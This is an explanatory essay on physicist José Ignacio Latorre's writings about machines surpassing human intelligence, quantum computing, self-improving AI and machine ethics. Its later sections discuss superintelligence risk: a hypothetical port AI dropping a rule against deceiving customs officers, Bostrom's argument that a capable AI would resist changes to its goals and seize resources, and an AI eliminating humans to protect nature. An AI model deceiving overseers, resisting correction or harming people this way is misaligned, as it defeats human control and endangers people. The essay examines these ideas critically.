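# José Ignacio Latorre on machines surpassing human intelligence and the long-term future of AI

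## Latorre's writings and his physicist's view of computation

José Ignacio Latorre (Barcelona, 1959) is a Spanish theoretical physicist who works on quantum computing and writes for the general public about artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2019 he has argued that machines will become more intelligent than people, that nothing will stop this, and that people should give machines an ethics before it happens. He approaches the question as a physicist, and holds that intelligence always needs some physical support and that a computer is one more device for using matter and energy.

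### Career and interests

Latorre took his doctorate at the University of Barcelona and became professor of theoretical physics there, working on particle physics, quantum field theory and quantum information. He also led a group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center that set out to build Spain's first quantum processor. In July 2020 he succeeded Artur Ekert, the founding director, as head of the Centre for Quantum Technologies, a research institute at the National University of Singapore (Centre for Quantum Technologies, 2020). He still held the post in September 2026, when Palomo (2026) interviewed him for the magazine *Ethic* in *El gran peligro de la IA es un declive ético*. The centre's *Letter from the Director* also lists a chair in physics at the university and the leadership of two national programmes, one for quantum computing and one for quantum processors. Planeta de Libros'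 publisher's biography, *José Ignacio Latorre Sentís*, also lists him as head researcher at a quantum centre in Abu Dhabi. That looks out of date, because the news aggregator GCC Research reports that the institute there has since appointed an acting chief researcher and kept Latorre as an outside adviser.

Latorre had used neural networks in his research for well over a decade before he wrote about their social consequences. In the early 2000s he helped to start the work that grew into the NNPDF collaboration, a group of particle physicists who study how a proton's momentum is divided among its quarks and gluons. Theory does not provide a formula for this distribution, and guessing one would bias the result, so the group uses neural networks to infer its shape from collision data. It makes many copies of the data, each with random shifts the size of the measurement errors, and trains a separate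 network on each copy. Where the networks disagree, the data do not settle the answer.

He also has a financial stake in quantum computing as a co-founder of Qilimanjaro, a Barcelona company that the publisher says is building the first quantum computer in southern Europe. He signs at least one of his essays on AI as a founding partner of the company. This stake is relevant when weighing his predictions about quantum computers, but less so for his writing on AI and ethics.

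### The texts

In the earliest relevant source, a 2017 video interview, Gema Castellano of the news site Informativos.net asked Latorre how quantum processors would change the world. He was then presenting *Cuántica*, his book on quantum physics for general readers. Castellano's written introduction says he complained that legislators were late to the subject of AI.

Latorre (2019) gave the fullest statement two years later, in *Ética para máquinas* ("Ethics for machines"). Estebaranz Escribano (2021) summarizes the book's five parts in order in a review also titled *Etica para máquinas*. "Machines without a soul" is a history of tools, from a bone club to the chess computer Deep Blue. "Machines that seem intelligent" covers how machines learn, first through rules from human experts and later through artificial neurons. The third part, which gives the book its name, is about what moral rules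 a machine could follow and who should be legally responsible for its mistakes. "Machines that will surpass us" covers self-improving AI. "Imitating the soul" is about whether a machine could love or feel, and how its ethics might change after people have written the first version.

Latorre has since produced shorter pieces. *El abismo ético* ("The ethical abyss"; Latorre, 2025) discusses AI and quantum computing together in a few pages, and is the best short source for his view of computation. *¿Ética para máquinas?* (Latorre, 2026), an essay in the May issue of the magazine *Telos*, discusses politics. In 2026 he also gave a long talk for Aprendemos Juntos, a Spanish series of educational videos, and published *Un nuevo contrato social* ("A new social contract"), which he wrote as a conversation with an AI agent. The bookseller Casa del Libro dates the English e-book, *A New Social Contract*,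 to 18 March 2026.

### General AI, superintelligence and the Singularity

According to Video Highlight's *Inteligencia artificial*, a machine-made summary of his Aprendemos Juntos talk, Latorre sorts AI into three levels and places today's AI on the lowest, as "moderate" AI.

General AI is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Latorre includes research among these tasks, and in the *Telos* essay he expects general AI to design experiments, interpret the data and propose theories. When IFT UAM-CSIC, a theoretical physics institute in Madrid, collected predictions for the next fifty years of quantum physics, he said he expected an "artificial scientist" to work alongside human ones.

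Latorre defines superintelligence as an intelligence far above the human level that can also improve itself. The requirement of self-improvement is his addition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book on the subject appears in the bibliography of the 2025 essay, defines superintelligence by performance alone, so a system could qualify without being able to redesign itself.

The Singularity is the point at which an AI can design a better version of itself, which then designs a better one, and so on. In an English excerpt from his 2019 book, Latorre traces the idea from a remark that Stanisław Ulam attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, through Vernor Vinge's 1993 article, to Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book.

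### Machines as a history of energy

In the opening chapter of *Ética para máquinas*, Latorre retells the history of technology as a history of energy. He argues that every instrument draws on some source of energy, and that machines have improved as people learned to manage that energy better. He begins with the ape in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001* who picks up a thigh bone and strikes with it. The ape supplies all the energy in the blow, but the bone changes where that energy goes. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so the energy is concentrated in the heavy end of the swinging bone, which has the most mass and moves fastest.

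A water mill goes further because the river does the work and the miller only directs it. A wall clock stores energy in a raised weight, a steam engine takes it from burning wood or coal, and a solar panel takes it from sunlight. Nuclear fission and fusion release energy from inside the atom, and people first used that energy for bombs. Latorre calls a person with any such tool, from an axe to a pair of glasses, an "augmented human". The tools so far extend only the body. They do not reason, and the people who use them remain responsible for what the tools do.

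He draws two predictions from this history: people will consume far more energy than they do now, and technology will solve the energy problem, leaving ethics as the hard one. He warns the reader not to take him too seriously. One of his supporting figures is doubtful. He writes that machines communicating with one another, including the "internet of things", consume as much energy as all humans. He does not say which kind of human consumption he means, but even counting only food, each person uses roughly 100 watts, which for nearly eight billion people comes to almost 7,000 terawatt-hours a year. Estimates at the time put the world's data centres and networks at several hundred terawatt-hours a year. His general point, that machines which process information have become large consumers of energy, holds without the exaggeration.

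### From the crude chip to the quantum computer

Computers are part of this history. Latorre writes in the 2025 essay that an ordinary chip still makes crude use of the laws of physics, because it uses the state of a great many atoms to represent a single bit, a 0 or a 1. He compares this to "killing flies with a cannon" (in translation). A quantum computer works directly with nature's basic elements. Its unit is the qubit, which can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1, until somebody measures it.

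The description of the chip is fair, but the extra atoms make it reliable. Each bit involves so many atoms that a few stray disturbances change nothing, and a chip can run for years with hardly an error. A single atom or a tiny superconducting circuit has no such protection, so engineers plan to spread each reliable qubit over many unreliable ones, perhaps hundreds, which brings back much of the bulk that Latorre finds wasteful. According to the machine-made summary of his talk, quantum computers also use less energy. That may prove true for some calculations, but today's superconducting machines must be cooled close to absolute zero, which takes kilowatts of power.

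Latorre's larger claim, that a quantum computer can explore an exponential number of possibilities at once, is partly right. Describing the state of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, one for each string of *n* zeros and ones. For 53 qubits that is about nine quadrillion, and a single operation can change all of them. But nobody can read the amplitudes. A measurement returns one 53-bit string at random, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. If a programmer merely puts all the possibilities into superposition and then measures, the result is no better than a guess. To do better, the programmer must make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up, which programmers know how to do only for certain kinds of problem.

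Searching a list shows how it works. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000,000 items is the right one, and that the only way to find it is to test items. An ordinary computer needs about 500,000 tests on average. Lov Grover found a quantum method in 1996. It starts with every item at an amplitude of 1/1,000, so that a measurement at this stage would find the right item one time in a million. Each step then flips the sign of the right item's amplitude and reflects all the amplitudes about their average. The first step lifts the right item from 0.001 to about 0.003, the second to about 0.005. After *k* steps its amplitude is

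sin((2*k* + 1)θ), where sin θ = 1/1,000.

The probability of measuring the right item peaks at almost 1 when *k* is about (π/4) × √1,000,000, or 785 steps. It is about one half after half as many steps. By 1,570 steps it has fallen back to nearly zero, which would not happen if the machine were simply checking every item in parallel.

The quantum search therefore takes about 640 times fewer steps. That is a large gain, but the speedup is a square root, far smaller than an exponential one, and computer scientists have proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better on this kind of search. The gain would disappear if each quantum step took 640 times as long as an ordinary one.

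Quantum computers offer exponential gains over the best known ordinary methods for some problems with more structure, such as simulating molecules or factoring large numbers. Latorre's warning that a powerful enough quantum computer could decipher all the secret transactions on the internet rests on factoring, but it is overstated. Peter Shor's 1994 factoring method would break the public-key systems that now protect much of the traffic. The main general threat to the ciphers that encrypt most of the data is Grover's method, which offers a smaller gain and can be countered with longer keys. In August 2024 the US standards institute NIST published replacements for the vulnerable public-key systems.

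Another claim in the 2025 essay needs correcting. Latorre writes that quantum computers of 53 qubits already exist, and that researchers have carried out a quantum calculation that the largest classical computer cannot reproduce. This describes October 2019, when Google's 53-qubit Sycamore chip took 200 seconds to draw samples from a random quantum circuit, a task that Google estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM replied within days that a supercomputer could do it in two and a half days. In 2021 a Chinese team produced equivalent samples in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. So classical machines had caught up with that calculation by the time the essay appeared, and quantum chips had long passed 53 qubits. IBM had shown one with more than 1,100 in 2023. The claim is easier to defend for newer hardware. In December 2024 Google announced that its 105-qubit Willow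 chip had run a harder version of the test in under five minutes, which it estimated would take a supercomputer 10²⁵ years. But Google picked this kind of task because it is hard to simulate, and success at it is little evidence that a quantum computer can do useful work.

### What quantum computing and AI could do for each other

Latorre expects quantum computing and AI to help each other. Training an AI takes enormous amounts of computing, so more powerful computers would speed it up. He describes hybrid methods in which neural networks learn by trial and error how best to control a quantum computer. He also describes attempts to replace the neural network with a quantum circuit, which would give a "quantum artificial intelligence".

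So far there is better evidence that AI can help quantum computers than that quantum computers can help AI. In 2024 Google researchers trained a neural network to work out which errors had occurred in a Sycamore quantum chip. It was more accurate than the leading existing methods, but too slow to correct a fast machine while it ran. In 2020 Latorre and three colleagues showed that even a single qubit can in principle learn to sort data into classes, if the program feeds the data in repeatedly. This result does not imply any gain in speed. Modern AI learns from huge quantities of ordinary data, and loading that data into a quantum computer can cancel out the time the quantum steps save.

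He is also more cautious about the hardware than the essay suggests. In June 2025 he wrote that nothing would prevent the construction of powerful quantum computers. Two months later, he told the host of The Quantum Insider's *The Quantum Economy Podcast* that building them at scale was still a problem for science rather than engineering, and that superconducting circuits, trapped ions and neutral atoms all faced obstacles that only basic research could remove. The two statements are compatible if the first means that such machines can be built and the second concerns how long that will take. The second carries more weight because it is awkward for the co-founder of a hardware company to say, although it suits the director of a research centre.

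The delay matters little for his forecast about AI. The English excerpt from the 2019 book lists quantum computers as only one of several things that will speed AI up, along with integrated circuits and inventions nobody can yet foresee, and the AI that Latorre imagines there outgrowing the human brain runs on silicon. Events since have supported him on this point, as the language models that now write software and prove theorems learned to do so on classical chips, the kind he calls crude. His main argument doesn't depend on anyone building a large quantum computer, which would only make AI advance faster.

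## Why he expects machines to surpass human intelligence

Latorre does not set out his case as a formal argument. He gives parts of it in the 2019 book and parts in later essays. Put in order, they come to six premises:

1. What matters about a machine's intelligence is how the machine behaves, whatever goes on inside it.
2. Most human behaviour is predictable enough to simulate, and intuition comes from training, so machines can match an ordinary person.
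3. Silicon is free of the limits that biology sets on the brain, so machines need not stop at the human level.
4. People will go on building more powerful and more autonomous AIs.
5. At some point one of these AIs will be able to improve itself.
6. Each improved version will design a better one, and the chain will not stop.

With all six, machines end up far more intelligent than people. Without the last two, Latorre can still argue that machines will surpass human intelligence, but not that the gap will widen quickly.

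### Matching an ordinary person

Latorre's first premise comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the 2025 essay, Latorre uses this idea to set aside whether an algorithm really has intuition or consciousness. For him, the important thing is whether anyone can distinguish its behaviour from a human's.

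Latorre writes that many people show no sign of extreme intelligence or well-developed intuition, and that their behaviour is largely predictable, so matching the average person seems a reasonable goal for a machine. He gives the example of an elderly widow who lives alone and starts to get calls from a kind, artificial voice. The AI, which engineers have trained on 100,000 similar cases, guesses which subjects she will enjoy, because people have much the same worries and all want to feel loved. On this account, intuition is learned from a great many examples, and a machine can have more of them than any person.

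Later evidence supports this part of the argument. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran Turing's game with five-minute conversations. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time when they didn't. The difference suggests that success in the game depends on acting as well as intelligence.

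The Turing test also cannot show that a machine is better than a person, only that it is equal to one. A machine that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly would reveal that it was not human, and Turing expected a well-programmed one to make deliberate mistakes. To claim that machines will surpass people, Latorre needs a different measure, such as success at problems that people have failed to solve.

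### Leaving the brain behind

In the English excerpt from the 2019 book, Latorre considers the change of substrate, the physical material in which thinking takes place, crucial. The brain depends on nerve tissue, the glial cells that support it and nutrients from the blood. It is small, and its parts die. An AI running on silicon could grow far larger and would not have to die. In the 2025 essay, he adds speed as a reason, since engineers want to train quickly an intelligence that took the genus *Homo* two million years to develop.

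Physics supports Latorre's view. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second and sends signals at up to about 120 metres a second, while a chip switches billions of times a second and its signals travel at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. Chips wear out, but engineers can copy a program exactly from an old machine to a new one, which nobody can do with a brain. Latorre even overstates the difficulty of matching the brain by saying it has hundreds of billions of neurons, when the usual estimate is about 86 billion.

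Silicon has its own limits, including power, cooling and distance. Latorre wonders whether a machine that creates itself would cover the earth. If it did, a signal would take at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side, or 200 million cycles of a 3-gigahertz processor, so the machine's parts would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

Size alone does not make a machine intelligent. The data centres of 2005 were already far bigger than a brain, yet no program running in them could hold a decent conversation. The change of substrate explains why machines need not stop at the human level, but Latorre still has to explain what would make them surpass it.

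### The chain of self-improvement

Latorre's explanation is the Singularity. The argument in the excerpt is that if people build ever more powerful and autonomous AIs, one of them will eventually be able to improve itself. Latorre believes people will build such AIs. In the book's first chapter, he writes that knowledge is unstoppable, and recalls that the physicists who built the atomic bomb for fear of a Nazi one kept working after Hitler's death. There are exceptions. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned human cloning, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human. But cloning never had anything like the commercial or military potential of AI.

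Latorre credits three thinkers with different ideas. According to Ulam, von Neumann remarked that technology was changing so fast that human affairs could not continue as before. This remark concerned technology in general and did not mention machines that design machines. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that artificial intelligences would surpass the human mind. Kurzweil, an inventor, added that people would leave their bodies and transfer their intelligence to machines. Latorre reports Kurzweil's idea but does not need it for his argument.

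The mechanism is closest to one that the British statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, though Good does not appear in the excerpt. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than they could. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Latorre describes how this might happen with neural networks. Designing a large network is extremely difficult, and in his account people at first control the programs that search for better designs. Later, an improved network plans the search, analyses itself and improves itself. Part of this had already happened when he wrote. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose designs for others, and after trying 12,800 designs they had an image classifier about as good as the best that people had designed.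 In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on the company's Gemini models, had sped up a calculation used to train those same models, which cut their training time by 1%.

Whether a loop like this leads to runaway growth depends on how the gains change from one round to the next. As a large simplification, suppose ability is a single number and the first round raises it by 50%.

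| Gain in each round | Ability after 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 58 times the start | Grows without limit |
| 50% divided by the number of the round (50%, 25%, 16.7%, 12.5% ...) | 3.7 times | Grows without limit, but needs about 2,600 rounds to reach 58 times |
| Half the previous gain (50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% ...) | 2.38 times | Never passes 2.4 times |

Ability grows without limit only if the sum of the gains does. In the last row the gains add up to no more than 100%, so ability levels off even though every version is better than the one before it. Latorre infers an intelligence "of brutal proportions" from "each version is better", but this follows only if the gains do not shrink too quickly.

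The length of each round matters too. With the constant 50% gain and a first round that lasts a year, an unlimited number of rounds fits into three years if each takes two thirds as long as the one before. That would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. If each round instead takes one and a half times as long as the one before, because the easy improvements are gone, ten rounds take 113 years.

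Latorre illustrates the chain with the example of a brilliant student. Good teachers show a teenager how to learn mathematics. The student surpasses them, goes to university, surpasses the wisest professors there, then visits the world's best universities and surpasses their leading researchers. From then on the student learns alone, chooses new lines of research and gets "better and better". Latorre argues that an advanced AI would do the same, without the limits of biology and perhaps with the help of quantum computers.

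The example shows that a student can overtake a teacher, which counters the objection that a machine can never know more than its makers. It does not show that the student can keep improving without diminishing returns, because Latorre assumes the continued improvement. The student also gains knowledge without rebuilding the brain that does the learning, and the Singularity depends on that rebuilding. Later, while discussing whether there would be one higher intelligence or several, Latorre writes that scientists working on difficult problems know they will advance only by joining forces. If that is right, a student working alone should slow down.

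According to Estebaranz Escribano's review, *Etica para máquinas*, Latorre also compares self-improvement to chess programs that get better by playing against themselves. Chess is a more useful comparison because it has produced results we can examine. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and games against itself, and after four hours it passed Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs. It improved much less in another five hours of training. People had written its learning method, and the program never changed it. AlphaZero also had perfect feedback, because the rules of chess determine who has won.

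Research in general shows shrinking returns of another kind. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping up the historic doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress continued because companies kept hiring. This evidence counts against an effortless chain of improvements, but it also suggests how Latorre could be right. An AI that can do research can be copied thousands of times, so the supply of researchers could grow far faster than hiring has ever allowed.

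### How sure he is, and by when

Latorre's confidence has varied without a clear trend. In 2019 the title of the book's fourth part was already a flat prediction, "Machines that will surpass us". The University of Barcelona's *Interview with J.I. Latorre in El Mundo*, a notice about a newspaper interview he gave when the book came out, says the book defends an "inevitable future" in which machines will be better than people and more ready to evolve. That description is the university's, but it fits the fourth part's title.

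Latorre is more hesitant in the 2025 essay. He writes that technology seems to be heading towards an AI that assists people and "perhaps" surpasses them, and he also uses "perhaps" when he mentions machines that build intellectually superior machines. But he has no doubt that machines will be able to beat people at tasks now left to intuition. The essay's outdated account of quantum hardware suggests that he wrote at least part of it around 2019 or 2020, so his hesitation may date from the same period as the book rather than from 2025.

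In his May 2026 *Telos* essay, Latorre called it "inexorable" that a person born today will be less intelligent than the machines around them. This is his firmest statement, but it is a weaker claim than predicting a Singularity, because machines could surpass that child through ordinary engineering, with people designing every new model. He discusses self-improving superintelligence separately in the essay, as something that would leave human science behind like a once-useful link in a chain.

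None of these texts gives a year for general AI or the Singularity. The closest they come is the lifetime of a child born in 2026, which could extend past 2100. Video Highlight's summary of his talk mentions only one period, the second half of this century, which he expects to be crucial for establishing ethical norms around technology. His sources were more willing to give dates. In 1993 Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came after 2030, and in 2005 Kurzweil put the Singularity at 2045. Latorre's caution avoids the risk of getting a date wrong, but it also makes his forecast very hard to disprove.

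### What AI could do by late 2026

In 2026, some of the evidence came from Latorre's own institute. In September he told Palomo that the Singapore centre's first paper written only by AI had come out that week. He said the AI had resolved a conjecture and written everything, including the abstract and references, and that the paper appeared under the name of the person who had guided the AI. In his talk that year he described what may be the same case. A postdoctoral researcher had used AI to solve a research problem and produce a complete paper, then had to decide whether to publish it as their own work. Latorre took the matter to the centre's 25 principal investigators, who agreed to hold a retreat about it.

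"A conjecture" can mean anything from a minor technical point to a famous problem, so the anecdote alone is weak evidence. Three other papers from his field, quantum information, give more detail about who did what.

In June 2026, Harvard researchers published *A Machine-Verified Proof of a Quantum-Optimization Conjecture*. The conjecture concerns a quantum method for labelling points around a ring with 0s and 1s so that as many neighbours as possible differ. It had been open for over a decade, and it held that *p* rounds of the method achieve exactly (2*p* + 1)/(2*p* + 2) of the best possible score, which is three quarters after one round and five sixths after two. The researchers translated the known parts into Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and reduced the rest to one open statement, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then proved.

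People did less of the preparation in July. The problem was about a Bell inequality, a limit on how strongly measurements on separated particles could agree if the particles carried predetermined results. Quantum particles can break this limit, and the question was whether any finite-dimensional quantum system reaches the greatest possible violation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a partial result and stopped. The researcher replied that it had given up too quickly, and about three hours later it had a full proof that no such system does. *The quantum supremum of the $I_{3322}$ Bell inequality is not attained* (2026) recounts that the draft was nearly unreadable and that most of the later work went into turning it into an argument specialists could follow.

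By November AI was also managing the research. For *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (2026) chose the problem and built the software in which many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model worked together. The copies looked for existing ideas, proposed and tested new ones, and supervised one another. Lean checked the result. The conjecture matters for Latorre's hopes about quantum computing because it implies that, for most inputs, quantum computers cannot exponentially reduce the number of times they consult their input unless the problem has special structure.

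Such work was becoming routine. Scientific American reported in 2026 that separate researchers using the same model had proved the same result about quantum encryption at almost the same time. Ananth, a researcher in the field, told the magazine that when somebody mentions an open problem, people now first check whether GPT can solve it.

In the 2025 essay, Latorre imagined a future algorithm that would do something harder, which was to prove Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture dates from 1742 and holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It was still unproved when the essay appeared, though in 2013 Harald Helfgott had proved a weaker version, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. None of the AI proofs described here settles Goldbach's conjecture, but they do confirm the broader prediction he used it to illustrate, that machines would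 solve problems people had failed to solve.

But finding a proof about a Bell inequality does not make a model any better at finding proofs. To improve themselves, AIs have to be good at AI research, which is often harder to check than a proof. Lean can reject a bad proof within minutes, so a model can fail thousands of times and still succeed, much as AlphaZero could lose thousands of games to itself. AlphaEvolve had a similar advantage when it was trying to speed up a calculation, because a program could time each version.

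Other parts of AI research have no such checker. In all three of the quantum papers, people chose which problem to attack. Designing a better AI also requires deciding which ideas deserve months of computing, and whether a higher test score means a more capable model or just one that is better at the test. If AIs cannot learn to make those decisions well, people will remain part of every round, and Latorre's chain will advance only as fast as they can work.

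## Whether machines will develop their own ethics

As long as people take part in every round of a machine's improvement, they can correct how it behaves. Latorre expects that control to end at the Singularity. In his account, people write the first ethics and put it into the machine, which then changes it to suit its goals.

### The first ethics and what follows

The clearest statement of this account comes from Estebaranz Escribano, who summarizes the book in an academic review. Estebaranz Escribano writes that a human has to supply the first ethics and that the AI will then adjust it to fit its objective better, much as people have adjusted theirs by becoming less violent. In this account, people will not be able to change the machines' behaviour or ethics after the Singularity, and can only hope that whoever programmed them chose well.

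A second academic reviewer, Dolores Rexachs del Rosario (2020), found the book less fatalistic, describing Latorre's view as "non-catastrophist" (in translation) and his argument as being that developing ethical AI depends on us. The two readings are compatible because humans control the first stage and have a deadline for it. In his 2026 *Telos* essay, Latorre answers "an emphatic yes" (in translation) to whether machines need ethics, and wants the work to start soon, before it is too late.

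In his first chapter, Latorre remarks only briefly that ethics remains in human hands "for the moment" (in translation). But the chapter offers a precedent for losing control. Many of the physicists at Los Alamos wanted to demonstrate the atomic bomb in Japan without killing anyone, but they had no say in the decision. They had not realized that they would lose control of the bomb once it existed. Latorre draws the lesson that people create instruments that go beyond their intended purpose. The comparison is limited, because control of the bomb passed from scientists to politicians and generals, who could still decide never to use it again. Nobody could make that decision for a machine that people could no longer correct.

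The idea that a machine will change its ethics to suit its goals also raises a problem, because the goals would then matter more than the ethics. Suppose engineers give a machine the goal of running a port as efficiently as possible, and add a rule against deceiving customs officers. If the machine revises its rules to serve its goal, it will drop this one as soon as honesty causes too much delay. It has no similar reason to drop the goal, because doing so would make the port less efficient. Bostrom makes the general argument in his 2014 book, and concludes that a capable AI would usually resist changes to its final goals. If he is right, adding moral rules to a badly chosen goal would give people little protection.

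### The robot and the bank robber

Latorre thinks people are not ready even for the first stage. In an example from the book that Estebaranz Escribano retells, an agitated person with a gun walks into a bank to rob it. Police officers confront the robber, who shoots one of them dead. A security robot that controls a rifle has the robber in its sights, and the question is what it should do.

Latorre starts with the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's rule against killing. According to the review, he finds it irrefutable because people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves, and he considers programming it into machines. A robot with this rule would not shoot a robber who has killed, even though the robber may kill again.

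This simplifies Kant's ethics. Kant's basic principle, the categorical imperative, is that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. He distinguished it from the golden rule, which Latorre's reasoning resembles. He also supported the death penalty for murder. "Shoot a gunman who is about to kill, if nothing else will stop them" is arguably a rule that everyone could follow, so a Kantian robot might fire too. Engineers could give a machine an absolute ban on killing, but Kant's ethics does not require one.

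The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham judged actions by how much they add to everyone's happiness. In the review, this principle quickly leads to the conclusion that the robot should shoot, because then only the robber dies, and otherwise more people die. But the robot cannot be sure of either outcome. Suppose that its shot would certainly kill and that every life counts equally. If there is a 50% chance that the robber will go on to kill three people, holding fire would lead to 1.5 deaths on average, compared with one from shooting, so the robot should shoot. At 20%, the average is 0.6 deaths, so it should not. The robot should shoot only if the chance is above one in three, and it has to estimate that chance from shouting and erratic movements, seconds after a killing.

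According to the review, Latorre concludes that the robot cannot solve the dilemma because people can't either. A police officer can act without a theory and explain the decision afterwards, but programmers have to decide in advance how the robot will respond. They cannot leave the question open, because a robot that does nothing also affects who lives. Whichever philosopher they follow, they impose on everyone an answer that is still disputed.

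The example supports a narrower conclusion, because societies often agree on a rule without agreeing on the philosophy behind it. In 1990, a United Nations congress adopted principles that allow police to shoot with intent to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Followers of Kant and Bentham could both accept that rule, and programmers could start from it, but the robot would still have to judge whether a shot was unavoidable. Training the robot on examples, as engineers now usually do, would not remove the disagreement, because someone has to choose the examples and say which responses were right.

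Latorre seems to have something like this in mind in the 2025 essay. He writes that people will have to decide together, through laws that respect diversity, how to use advanced technology and who supervises it. He warns that otherwise the relationship between machines and humans could turn into a struggle "that we will lose" (in translation).

### One supreme intelligence or many

The outcome of such a struggle might depend on how many superintelligences there were. In the English excerpt from the book, Latorre writes that he can defend either answer, one or several, and then argues for each.

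Latorre argues that a supreme intelligence should be peaceful because it could provide for itself and grow without obstacles, so it would gain nothing from violence. If it met another, the two would merge into something more powerful, just as scientists work together on problems that none of them could solve alone. The result would be a singleton, a single dominant intelligence.

But scientists collaborate because each lacks something. Latorre himself quotes Jean-Jacques Rousseau's remark that every social relation is "a sign of insufficiency". An intelligence that can provide itself with everything has little reason to join another. Scientists who work together also remain separate people with their own aims. If one superintelligence wanted to preserve forests and another to explore space, they could trade favours and stay apart without either giving up its goal.

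Latorre adds a model from economics. Two people put money into a common pot, and a random draw decides who takes it all. A program repeats this among many agents until one agent owns everything.

To see why, suppose 1,000 agents start with one unit each and always stake all they have. The first draw leaves 999 agents in the game, one of them with two units. Each further draw eliminates another agent, so after 999 draws a single agent owns all 1,000 units. Smaller stakes only delay this. If the agents risk one unit at a time in fair draws, the sum of the squares of their holdings grows by 2 per draw on average. That sum has to rise from 1,000 to 1,000,000 before one agent owns everything, which takes an average of 499,500 draws.

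The winner needs luck but no intelligence. A single owner emerges because agents who have lost everything cannot return, and Latorre acknowledges that loans, inheritances and lotteries bring real people back into the game. If each agent paid 1% of its holdings into a fund after every draw, and the program shared the fund equally, each would receive 0.01 units, so nobody would be left with nothing and nobody could keep everything. The model therefore offers little evidence about minds. It is also a poor illustration of Latorre's argument, because the winner ruins 999 others, whereas his peaceful intelligences unite by choice.

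His argument for several intelligences is better. Many intelligent people with different approaches advance a field faster than one very intelligent person. In biology, a species that relies entirely on its fittest individual cannot adapt when conditions change. For example, much of Ireland's population in the 1840s depended on one potato variety, the Lumper, and blight destroyed the crop. Latorre concludes that an advanced AI should maintain other intelligences independent of itself, with different levels of ability and subtly different objectives.

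A singleton could get some of this variety without any rivals. It could run many separately trained networks inside itself and compare their answers, as the NNPDF physicists do, though it would still be exposed to any mistake that all the networks shared. It could also keep independent minds as advisers and make sure none could challenge it. Bostrom, who introduced "singleton" in this sense, uses the word for any world order with a single decision-maker at the top, so this arrangement would still count as one.

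Latorre does not choose between the two possibilities. He adds only that a singleton would be so alone that it would become "supremely bored", which assumes it would have something like human feelings.

### Would a superintelligence be peaceful?

Whether a superintelligence would be peaceful matters more for people than whether it would be alone. The main objection to Latorre's claim comes from Bostrom's book, which Latorre cites without discussing the argument.

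Bostrom understands intelligence as skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and argues that it can be combined with almost any goal. A highly intelligent machine could have the sole goal of making as many paper clips as possible. He adds that many of the same intermediate steps would help a machine reach very different goals, such as staying switched on and gaining energy, materials and computing power. Even without hating anyone, the paper-clip machine would take resources that people need to live, because it could turn them into paper clips.

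On this view, whether a machine benefits from violence depends on its goals and on who is in its way. Latorre assumes that the machine could grow without obstacles. But he insists in his first chapter that energy is not free and has to come from somewhere. An AI that kept growing would sooner or later need energy and land that people were using.

The history of human violence does not support the claim. Estebaranz Escribano's review cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that people have become much less likely to die by violence. Pinker's explanations include states that punish attackers, and trade, which makes other people more valuable alive. Neither would restrain a machine that had no equal and needed nothing from us. Latorre also writes that early humans began to subjugate the other species once they had tools and hunted in teams, which is a closer and less comforting parallel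 to a superintelligence living among people.

Bostrom's argument shows that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal, but not how likely that is when developers try to train it to behave well. Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that a machine could be extremely good at reaching its goals without being moved by such truths.

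One of Latorre's own examples supports Bostrom. In Estebaranz Escribano's summary, a machine programmed to protect the environment might get rid of humans because they are the most destructive species, or it might move them to a clean and self-sustaining way of life. Both would satisfy the instruction, so the choice depends on what else the machine values. According to Video Highlight, Latorre still raised this worry in his 2026 talk, saying that a superintelligence might regard people as obsolete or harmful to the Earth and put restoring nature ahead of their survival.

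Taken literally, this contradicts the claim that a supreme intelligence would find no benefit in violence. Both can be true only if the machine's peacefulness depends on its goals including human welfare, or on people not getting in its way. Latorre does not state this condition, but his argument depends on it. If intelligence alone made machines peaceful, the ethics people gave them would hardly matter, and there would be no hurry to provide one.

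With that condition, he and Bostrom agree that a great deal depends on what people put into the machine at the start. But Latorre expects the machine's ethics to keep changing, perhaps for the better, while Bostrom expects the machine to protect its final goals from change.

### Friendship and consciousness

A machine could change its ethics without being conscious, because a program can test which rules help it reach its goal and discard the others. Latorre is more interested in how people will respond to such machines. In the first chapter, he asks whether people could simulate the human soul without understanding it. He uses "soul" colloquially, to mean that we can make friends with an intelligence, whatever it is made of. He predicts that people will confide in AIs, insult them, plead with them, "divorce" the ones they dislike, and smile at a machine's soft words of love even if everything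 about them is false.

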